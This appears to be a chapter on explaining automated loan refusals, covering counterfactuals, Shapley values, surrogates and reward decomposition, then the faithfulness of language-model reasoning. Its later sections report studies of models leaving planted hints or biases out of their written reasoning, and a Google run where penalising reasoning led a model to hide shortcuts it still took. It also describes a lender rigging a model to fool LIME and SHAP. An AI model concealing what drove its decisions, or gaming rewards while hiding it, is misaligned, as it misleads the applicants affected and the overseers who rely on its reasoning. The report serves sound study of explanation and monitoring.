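A lender that can replay a decision can also run the same policy on inputs that differ from the applicant's. In the invented case, if the lender removes the applicant's one missed payment and runs the policy again, the agent approves her. The lender learns this about the policy without reading its internal numbers.

Most post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, rely on experiments of this kind. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. An attribution assigns each input a share of the result. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy. A reward decomposition splits the agent's estimate of future reward into parts. Because these methods answer different questions, they can give a lender several different "main reasons" for one refusal, all of them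 accurate.

### Counterfactual explanations

As before, the invented agent approves an application if V is above 0, where

V = 0.05 × (monthly income − 1,500) − 40 × (missed payments) + 2 × (months at address) − 30

For the applicant, with 2,100 euros, one missed payment and 10 months, any one of these changes would have been enough:

- no missed payment, which gives V = 20
- an income above 2,500 euros, since V is exactly 0 at 2,500
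- more than 20 months at her address, since V is exactly 0 at 20

Smaller changes can also work together. With 2,300 euros and 16 months, V is 2.

A neural network has no short formula to solve, so software has to search for the changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as a minimisation:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

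Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the policy's output for the altered data, and y′ the lender's target output, such as 1 euro. The first term measures how far the output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The software solves for x′, then raises the weight λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

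Which change is nearest depends on how the developers measure distance. In raw numbers, removing the missed payment is a change of 1, staying longer at the address a change of 10 and earning more a change of 400, so removing the missed payment looks by far the nearest. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median. If that gap is 500 euros for income and 10 months for time at an address, the distances become 0.8 and 1. If more than half of applicants have no missed payments, the gap for that input is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so the developers have to pick a scale. If they count one missed payment as 1, earning more becomes the nearest change.

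A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for input changes that would have given each student an average predicted grade. With an unscaled distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which was coded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two codes, the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the inputs kept the grades realistic.

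The restricted search also changed every black student's race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

### Changes a person can make

The applicant can't undo a missed payment, although she can dispute the entry if it is wrong. She can reach 21 months at her address only by waiting until November 2027. Developers have to specify in the search software which inputs a person can change and in which direction, or its results may include impossible changes, such as a lower age.

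Changing one input can also change another. Suppose she takes the lender's figure of 2,500 euros as advice and finds a job in another city that pays 2,600. She has to move, so her months at the address fall to zero, and V becomes 55 − 40 + 0 − 30 = −15. The agent refuses her again, even though the lender's statement about income was true if her other inputs stayed the same.

It helps to run two searches. A search over all the inputs explains the refusal, and a search over the inputs she can change gives her advice. Running only the second would leave out the missed payment, the reason she most needs to know about if the entry is an error.

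With a language-model agent, a single run on an altered file proves little, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The lender can instead run the original and altered files 50 times each and compare the number of approvals. If removing the missed payment raises approvals from 4 in 50 to 41 in 50, the missed payment clearly mattered, but the lender would be wrong to tell the applicant that she would certainly have received the loan without it.

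### Giving each input a share

American lenders usually have to give reasons for a refusal, and a ranking of the inputs looks like a natural way to find them. The best-known ranking method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The share of input *j* is

φ(j) = Σ over J: [ |J|! · (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and J runs over every set of inputs that doesn't contain *j*. To calculate v(J), the lender gives the inputs in J the applicant's values, gives all the others the values of some reference person, and runs the policy. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input *j* switches from the reference's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in J have switched beforehand. SHAP, the most popular version of the method, averages over many people's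 data in place of a single reference.

The reference is the average applicant, who has an income of 2,500 euros, half a missed payment and 20 months at the address. The agent values that application at +40 euros. Replacing the average figures with the applicant's own lowers this value by 20 euros for her income, 20 for her missed payment and 20 for her time at the address. These changes add up to −60 euros, the difference between the reference value of +40 and her value of −20. The order of the replacements doesn't matter here, because the formula adds separate terms.

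The tie disappears if the lender picks someone else for the comparison.

| Reference (income; missed payments; months) | Income | Missed payment | Months at address | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (2,500; 0.5; 20) | −20 | −20 | −20 | −60 | None |
| Typical approved applicant (3,000; 0; 15) | −45 | −40 | −10 | −95 | Income |
| Applicant who only just passed (1,900; 0; 6) | +10 | −40 | +8 | −22 | Missed payment |

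Every row uses the same policy and the same refused applicant, and all the arithmetic is correct. In the last row, her income and time at the address even count in her favour. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing the missed payment could choose the second row.

American law leaves this choice open. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods, comparing the applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. In the invented case, one method would pick out the missed payment and the other would produce a three-way tie.

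*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the cutoff. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where she fell short. A comparison with somebody far above the cutoff doesn't do that well. The paper examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo set out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022). The procedure allows a reference near the cutoff, but its illustration uses a much more favourable profile. The case for a reference near the cutoff is persuasive in Europe too, where the explanation is supposed to help the person contest the decision.

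Comparing a refused applicant with people close to the cutoff still requires choosing which of those people to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated 300,000 credit records in each of five runs, trained a model to predict default and declined the riskiest 20%. They then explained 400 refusals per run by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. Switching from randomly chosen people in that group to those most similar to the refused applicant changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference mattered far more than the model's errors.

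One of their applicants had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a card limit. Compared with the random group, the late payment accounted for more than the whole gap in the score, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Compared with the similar group, card use became the main reason, accounting for about two thirds of the gap. They picked this case for its large change, so it isn't typical. To anyone who finds the change alarming, they reply that an attribution correctly accounts for the comparison once somebody has chosen it, and that the choice is a matter of policy. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means a lender should choose and record its reference group before it sees any complaints.

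### When inputs work together

An explanation based on Shapley values can leave out the correction that would help an applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Each input in the pair adds nothing if it is counted before the other and 4 points if it is counted after, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 2. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would remove 4 points, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

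Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss faults that contributed to the decision. Suppose a policy adds a penalty when at least one of two faults is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting either fault alone leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter explaining the decision.

An exact calculation needs a run of the policy for every combination of switched inputs, so each added input doubles the number of runs. Three inputs need 8 runs, six need 64 and thirty need about a billion. Lenders can instead estimate the values from a sample or group related inputs. Grouping also helps avoid impossible combinations. If software takes a customer's balance from one record and her credit limit from another, but leaves the percentage in use unchanged, the three figures are inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov switch them together for this reason.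 Their method can therefore identify card debt as the main reason for a decision, but can't tell whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

### A simpler model fitted to the policy

To build a surrogate, developers run the policy on many applicants and train a short decision tree or weighted sum to reproduce its decisions. LIME, a popular method from 2016, does this for one person at a time. It makes random variations of that person's data, runs the policy on them and fits a weighted sum, giving more weight to variations closer to the original data.

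A surrogate that gives the right answer for one applicant can still misdescribe the policy. Suppose the developers fit a tree with a single question to the invented agent and get "refuse anyone with a missed payment". This rule gives the right answer for the refused applicant, but the agent approves somebody with one missed payment, 10 months at her address and an income of 3,000 euros (V = 25), and refuses somebody with no missed payments, 10 months at her address and an income of 1,500 euros (V = −10).

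Average agreement can hide such errors. A surrogate that matches the agent on 95% of 10,000 applicants is wrong about 500 of them. If all 500 are among the 1,000 closest to the cutoff, it is wrong about half of the cases that were hardest to decide. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how accurate a surrogate is, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of people it covers. They also found that local surrogates can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even when there is only one input.

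Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if a simple model were completely faithful to the original, people could already understand the original and wouldn't need an explanation, so any surrogate they do need must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument works well against a surrogate that a company presents as a full account of its policy. It doesn't apply to narrower claims that the lender can check with one run, such as the claim that the agent would have approved her without the missed payment. A surrogate can show staff roughly how the agent behaves, but it is a poor basis for a letter because the lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied.

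### Splitting the reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning offers a kind of explanation that an ordinary default model doesn't. Its reward is often a sum, such as revenue minus losses at Advanzia, and developers can train it to estimate each part separately. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). For each part *c* of the reward, the agent keeps its own estimate and corrects it after every action:

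Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a) ]

This is the usual training update with two changes. The reward r_c is only one part of the total reward, and a* is the next action with the highest total across all the parts. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the parts add up to the figure it used to decide the case.

Suppose the lender had trained its agent this way. For the refused applicant, the agent might have estimated 110 euros of interest and fees and 130 euros of losses from default, for a total of −20, compared with 0 for refusing. Without the missed payment, the estimated loss falls to 90 and the total rises to +20. She would learn from these figures, but not from a list of inputs or a counterfactual, that the agent compared what the lender might earn with what it might lose, and that the missed payment raised the estimated loss.

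The lender has to plan for this before training. It can also estimate the parts later by running the finished policy in the simulator, but those estimates would have played no role in the decision. Errors in the parts can also cancel out. Estimates of 210 and 230 euros would give the same −20 and the same refusal, so testing the agent's decisions wouldn't reveal that both figures were 100 euros too high. To find such errors, the developers need to compare each part with what happens in the simulator. The method doesn't help with a language-model agent, which doesn't add up expected rewards when it reads a loan file.

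### When one decision leads to another

The agent that refused the applicant also adjusts credit limits every month, and its earlier decisions shape the inputs to its later ones. Suppose a customer owes 900 euros on a limit of 1,000, and the agent refuses to raise the limit partly because she is using 90% of it. If the agent had raised her limit to 1,400 the month before, she would be using 64%. The explanation "You are using too much of your limit" describes the input accurately, but the agent helped produce that input. The lender should trace such inputs back through the decision log before presenting them as facts about the customer.

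A decision may also depend on estimated future earnings. Suppose raising the limit would earn 12 euros this month and an estimated 300 afterwards, while waiting would earn 10 now and an estimated 305 afterwards. With γ at 0.99, raising is worth 309 euros and waiting about 312, so the agent waits even though raising the limit would earn more this month. An explanation that covers only the customer's present data would miss this, so the lender should show the agent's estimates for this month and for later separately.

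Counterfactuals become ambiguous too. "What if her income had been higher?" could mean that only this month's income was higher, or that she had earned more all year, in which case the agent would probably have set different limits in the spring and her balance would now be different. The lender can answer the first question by running the policy once, but the second requires the simulator, and that answer is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how customers behave. Lenders will usually do better to give the first answer and say that it concerns a single decision.

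### Proofs and experiments against attribution

An applicant who reads that her income counted for −45 can't rely on that figure to tell her whether earning a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes SHAP. In these methods, the shares add up to the gap between her result and the reference, and each input is treated separately when the inputs don't interact. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, no test that uses only these shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near her data.

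For income alone, the share of −45 depends only on the agent's value at an income of 2,100 and at 3,000. A policy whose value rises steadily between the two could give the same share as one whose value dips until 2,300 and then climbs steeply, but under the second, a raise of 100 euros would count against her.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this on eight standard data sets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test examples. They tried to judge from the attributions alone whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by running each network on copies of the example with the input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.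 Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did better on some of the tables.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which these methods describe correctly, so the invented formula is safe. For the models it does cover, the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every attribution misleads. A lender that knows its policy is simple may have other grounds for trusting the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly which question matters and running the model until it is answered. In their example, about 20,000 runs were enough to find out, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responded to small changes in ten inputs. That many runs would take very little computing for a network as small as Advanzia's, but a lot for a large language model.

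*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. If income and average bank balance carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a policy that relies on income and another may produce an equally good policy that relies on the balance. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two policies. The lender owes an explanation of the policy it used, so it can give up stability. But it should expect the main reasons in its letters to change after retraining, even if hardly any decisions change.

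### Explanations built to mislead

A dishonest lender can design a policy to produce harmless-looking explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using data that included a German set of 1,000 credit applicants. LIME and SHAP both run a model on artificial variations of a person's data, which are often unrealistic, such as a record with half a missed payment. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these variations. Their model applied a discriminatory rule, such as one based on gender, to real cases and a harmless rule to the artificial ones. The explanations then tended to attribute decisions to the input used by the harmless rule. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

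The experiment covered methods as they stood in 2020 and assumed a lender who wanted to cheat. Honest lenders can still learn from it, because a policy may behave strangely on impossible data even if nobody intends it to. Lenders can reduce this risk by using real applicants as references and switching related inputs together.

### When an explanation tells the reader anything

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what an honest and perfectly calculated explanation reveals beyond the decision itself. If the applicant knows only that the policy is a decision tree, the refusal rules out every tree that would have approved her. An explanation is informative, in the paper's sense, if it also rules out some way the policy might treat other people.

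By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. A counterfactual that is just some altered record with a different outcome is also uninformative for very complex policies, because such a policy could give any outcome for a record that differs from it by one euro. A guaranteed nearest counterfactual is always informative, because every record closer to hers must get the same refusal. Ordinary search software doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help either.

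Günther and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations good heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs, and they recommend adding information about how simple or stable the policy is. They also apply a strict standard, under which an explanation must rule out a possibility with certainty. An explanation that only makes some policies much less likely gets no credit, although people rely on that kind of evidence all the time.

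A lender could supply the missing information by building the agent so that its valuation never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. The statement that she needed more than 2,500 euros would then hold for every higher income. Without such a constraint, the lender could run the policy on every whole-euro income from 2,501 to 5,000, which takes 2,500 runs, and report whether the agent would have approved all of them.

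### Matching methods to the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They weighted the ratings by what they think each article of the Act demands. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which finds short rules covering similar cases, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, a surrogate made of rules, scored 0.67. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, did well on faithfulness but got the lowest mark for stability because repeated searches can give different answers.

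ChatGPT drafted the first ratings from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then revised them all in light of published studies, so the scores are judgments rather than measurements. The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights, but that does little to show whether the ratings themselves are right. They gave SHAP full marks for including the inputs that matter and leaving out those that don't. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is generous if the reader wants to know what would happen after a small change in the inputs. The list of properties is more useful than the ranking because it gives a lender specific things to test on its own agent.

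### A policy people can read

Günther and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to these methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The alternative is a policy readable enough to need no separate explanation, such as a scorecard, a shallow decision tree or an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The invented formula is an additive model.

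Developers can restrict an agent to such a form during training. They can also train a neural network first, fit a short tree to its decisions and put the tree into service. The tree is then the policy itself rather than a surrogate for it, so it is easy to explain exactly, and the argument of Afroogh and colleagues no longer applies. The tree may earn less than the network, which the lender can check by running both in its simulator. It might find, for instance, that the tree decides 4% of cases differently and reduces profit by 2%. If the loss is that small, the lender will have trouble justifying the network to a customer or a regulator.

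Readability has limits. A tree with 3,000 branches is no easier to follow than a network. Even an additive model can have curves so jagged that SHAP values are uninformative about it, as Günther and colleagues proved. A readable policy may also rely on the output of an unreadable model, such as a default probability. People may be able to read every entry in a policy, as with the Rappi agent's table, and still have to guess at the reasons. But for a decision based on a few figures, a readable policy should be the starting point, and the developers should have to show what a network adds.

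### Choosing a method

The choice should start from the question the lender needs to answer.

| Question | Method | What to settle before release |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactuals | Distance measure; which inputs people can change |
| Which inputs counted most against her? | Shapley values | Reference group; which inputs to group |
| What did the agent expect to gain or lose? | Reward decomposition | Parts of the reward, before training |
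| How does the agent behave in general? | Surrogate | Range of applicants it covers |
| How exactly did the agent reach this result? | Readable policy | Form of the policy, before training |

If a readable policy performs nearly as well, the lender should use it and skip the other methods. Otherwise, it can base each explanation on counterfactuals, because it can check every one by running the policy. If the law requires principal reasons, the lender should add an attribution that uses a reference near the cutoff, and state the comparison in the letter, for example "compared with applicants we only just approved, your missed payment counted most against you". If the counterfactuals and the attribution point to different inputs, staff should find out why before they write to the applicant. Often the inputs work together and no single one was decisive, in which case the letter should say so.

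### Tests before release

Two common faithfulness tests can give opposite results for the same explanation. Suppose an agent refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has lived at their address for less than 12 months. An applicant has both problems, but the lender names only the missed payment. One test keeps the missed payment and replaces every other input with a reference value. The explanation passes, because the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. The other test removes the missed payment and keeps everything else. The explanation now fails, because the agent still refuses her. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tester must first decide what the explanation means. The lender should run the first test if it claims that the missed payment was sufficient for a refusal, but it needs the second if it claims that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

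To test counterfactuals, the lender should run the released policy on every altered record and require the promised decision each time. It should then vary each record slightly, for example by 10 euros of income or one month, to see whether the approval holds. A search on a fine grid will show how often the software missed a smaller change that would have led to the same decision.

Developers can test an attribution method by training a policy that refuses people only for missed payments and checking that the method identifies missed payments as the reason. They can also scramble the weights in the real network and run the method again. If the explanations hardly change, they came from the applicants' data and not from the policy. The lender should also repeat the attribution with each reference group it could reasonably have chosen and record how often the main reason changes. If the figure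 is near the 32% that Sudjianto and Burakov found, the lender has good grounds for not giving applicants a single main reason.

As with the decision log, a small random sample can easily miss rare faults. The lender should draw extra cases near the cutoff, where small errors in an explanation are most likely to reverse its meaning. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the policy.

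## Using the agent's own written reasoning as an explanation

A language-model agent writes explanations in plain sentences, which can make attribution and the other post-hoc methods seem unnecessary. Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model will also write a self-explanation if staff ask for its reasons after the decision.

The model generates both the written reasoning and the self-explanation in the same way as any other output, and nothing in that process guarantees that either matches what led to the refusal. A lender might still want to use them, for different reasons. The written reasoning is already in the decision log next to the prompt and the tool calls, and because it dates from before the refusal, it looks like a record of how the decision was made. The self-explanation takes almost no effort to produce and can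 address the applicant directly, as briefly as the lender likes.

A self-explanation is the weaker of the two, because the model writes it in a new run, after being given the decision. If the prompt wrongly stated that she had been approved, the model would probably justify the approval just as fluently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the explanation, like the decision, can change from one run to the next. It also warns that asking for an explanation along with the answer can make the answer worse, so a lender should test that request before adding it to a live prompt.

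### Three ways for reasoning to mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model has already settled on an answer and the text only justifies it. Testers change something in the input that affects the answer, then look for it in the text.
- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. Testers alter or cut the text and see whether the answers get worse.
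- The text carries information in its exact wording that a human reader can't see. Testers reword it, keep the meaning, and check whether performance drops.

No single test catches all three problems. The first matters most for a refused loan, because the applicant can't contest the decision using a justification that was written to fit it.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test of such justifications, the tester gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

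In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used six types of hint on exam questions, including graduate-level science. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed account is no safer to rely on. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

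Young repeated the test on 12 openly released models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning mentioned them in 39.7% to 89.9% of those runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of a mention. Two ways of judging the same text also gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%. A supplier's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the lender knows how the supplier measured it.

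The differences between hints may matter more to a lender than the overall rates. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 53.9% of cases when it was a professor's opinion, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Loan files contain similar hints of both kinds, such as a branch manager's comment that the applicant seems risky or a note that the lender refused her last year.

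Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answers mentioned it in only 28.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in an answer. Part of the gap may be harmless, since an answer to an exam question has little room for such remarks. But a lender that copies the model's final answer into a letter is using the text that more often omits the decisive influence.

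*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints, although models trained to reason did better than others.

### Loans, hiring and admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the lender's situation. The researchers had seven models, most of them from 2025, decide which loans to approve, which candidates to interview and which students to admit. A separate language model read a few of the files and proposed factors that might sway the decision. For each factor, software wrote two versions of every file, one with the factor and one without, and the researchers counted how often the decision flipped. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in no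 more than 30% of the flipped cases.

On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones. In pairs where the decision differed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model refused one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Five of the seven models tested favoured women by roughly 2 or 3 percentage points without citing gender, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

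The debt ratio may still have been a real reason for that refusal, since a lower ratio might have led to approval in both versions. But the text leaves out religion, the factor that differed between the two cases. An applicant who read it could sensibly pay off some debt and still never learn that her religion had counted.

These effects are averages over many files and don't establish why a model refused any one person. The rewritten files may also have differed in more than the intended factor. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. The exercise shows that a sentence in a prompt can be enough to make an agent omit a factor in its decisions from its written reasoning.

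Checking the reasoning for prejudiced language isn't an adequate substitute for testing with paired files. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with most correlations below 0.6. A reader could also see bias where there is none. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds in its loan reasoning but dismissed them as irrelevant to underwriting, and only a rerun can show whether they affected its decisions.

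### Google's accidental penalty

A lender that finds an embarrassing sentence in its agent's reasoning may want to train the agent to stop writing such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to the reward, was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

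Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

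This was one small run, and none of Google's released models came from it. But in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was why it stopped mentioning them in the first run.

The same lesson applies to credit. Suppose the lender penalises its agent whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The agent can avoid the penalty by ignoring the neighbourhood or by using it without mentioning it. If neighbourhood helps predict profit, and profit is also part of the reward, the second option earns more reward. The lender would end up with presentable reasons, an unchanged policy and no trace of the problem in its logs. It should instead remove the neighbourhood from the file, then use paired files to check whether the agent is inferring it from other information.

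Scoring only the letters to applicants may also make the agent's written reasoning less reliable as an explanation. In small experiments reported in *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model when its final output mentioned a form of cheating, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. Training an agent to write politely or briefly differs because it doesn't involve scoring which reasons the agent gives.

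A lender that uses another company's model is also exposed to that company's training mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident at the company. The lender can't detect this from the reasoning text, so it should ask the supplier whether the model's reasoning was ever scored during training.

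### When the text is informative

None of this makes the text worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or whether an employee would leave. Five other language models saw a decision and tried to predict the decision on a record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects on balance:

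(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The conclusion was the same when their written reasoning replaced the self-explanations. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

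However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose straight on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Even if a lender's explanations are useful on average, the one an applicant receives can be badly wrong about their case.

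Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. If an agent has to work out an average income from fourteen irregular payments, it may need to write down the sums, and a reviewer can change one of them and see whether the decision changes accordingly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful under these conditions, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) show that even necessary reasoning can leave out something that mattered.

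Many credit decisions are too easy to give this assurance, because a current model can refuse an applicant on the basis of three facts without writing anything first. The lender can check whether the agent needs its written reasoning by running a few hundred old applications with the reasoning switched off. If nearly all the decisions stay the same, the agent didn't need the text to make them.

Newer models need written reasoning less. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Google also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. One is that competitors could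 train on it. A lender may therefore receive a summary, which adds another step between the applicant and the computation.

### What a lender may quote

The lender should first compare the agent's written reasoning with the applicant's file, which takes a minute and requires no reruns. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates in questions about films and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A lender that repeated such a complaint to an applicant would tell her something false about her file.

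A stated reason can be true of the file and still have made no difference to the decision. If the stated fact is correct, the next step is therefore to change it and run the agent again. Rastogi did this by adding the missing fact to the profile. In one group of three models, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. There was no clear effect in a second group, or in the first group when it chose from six candidates instead of four.

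Suppose the invented lender replaces its agent with a language model, and the applicant's file now includes a branch manager's comment that she "seemed unsure of her plans". The model's reasoning cites the missed payment and her short time at the address, and it refuses her. Asked afterwards, it writes that her income was too low. The lender runs each version of the file 50 times, with these invented results:

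| Change to the file | Approvals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| No missed payment | 41 |
| 30 months at her address | 6 |
| Income of 2,800 euros | 5 |
| No comment from the branch manager | 29 |

The lender can give her the missed payment as a reason. It can't give the address or the income, because differences of one or two approvals in 50 could easily be chance. It also has to tell her about the comment, which neither text mentioned. If staff had tested only the reasons the model wrote down, they would have confirmed the missed payment but never tested the comment. The reruns should therefore cover every input that could plausibly matter, including any that paired files showed to have an effect before release.

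In a letter, the lender may therefore state something as a reason only if it is true of the file and changing it changes the decision, regardless of who or what first suggested it. The model's text is a good source of possible reasons to test. Anything in it that fails the test, or that the lender can't test, is only a record of what the model wrote.

The applicant may still be entitled to that record, since it contains statements about her that the lender's system generated. The lender should then label it accurately, for example: "Before refusing your application, the system wrote that your time at your address suggested instability. We tested this and found no sign that it affected the result." It should mark each self-explanation with the date staff requested it, so that nobody mistakes it for text written before the decision. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version and the lender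 can't rerun it, the lender can't present any of the text as the reason, however plausible it sounds.

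## What can truthfully be said about the agent's goal

By rerunning an altered file, a lender can show an applicant that her missed payment made the difference. She may still ask what the system was trying to achieve, and the lender might answer in any of these ways:

- "We trained the system to maximise our long-run profit."
- "The system behaves as if it maximises our profit."
- "The system refused you in order to protect our profit."

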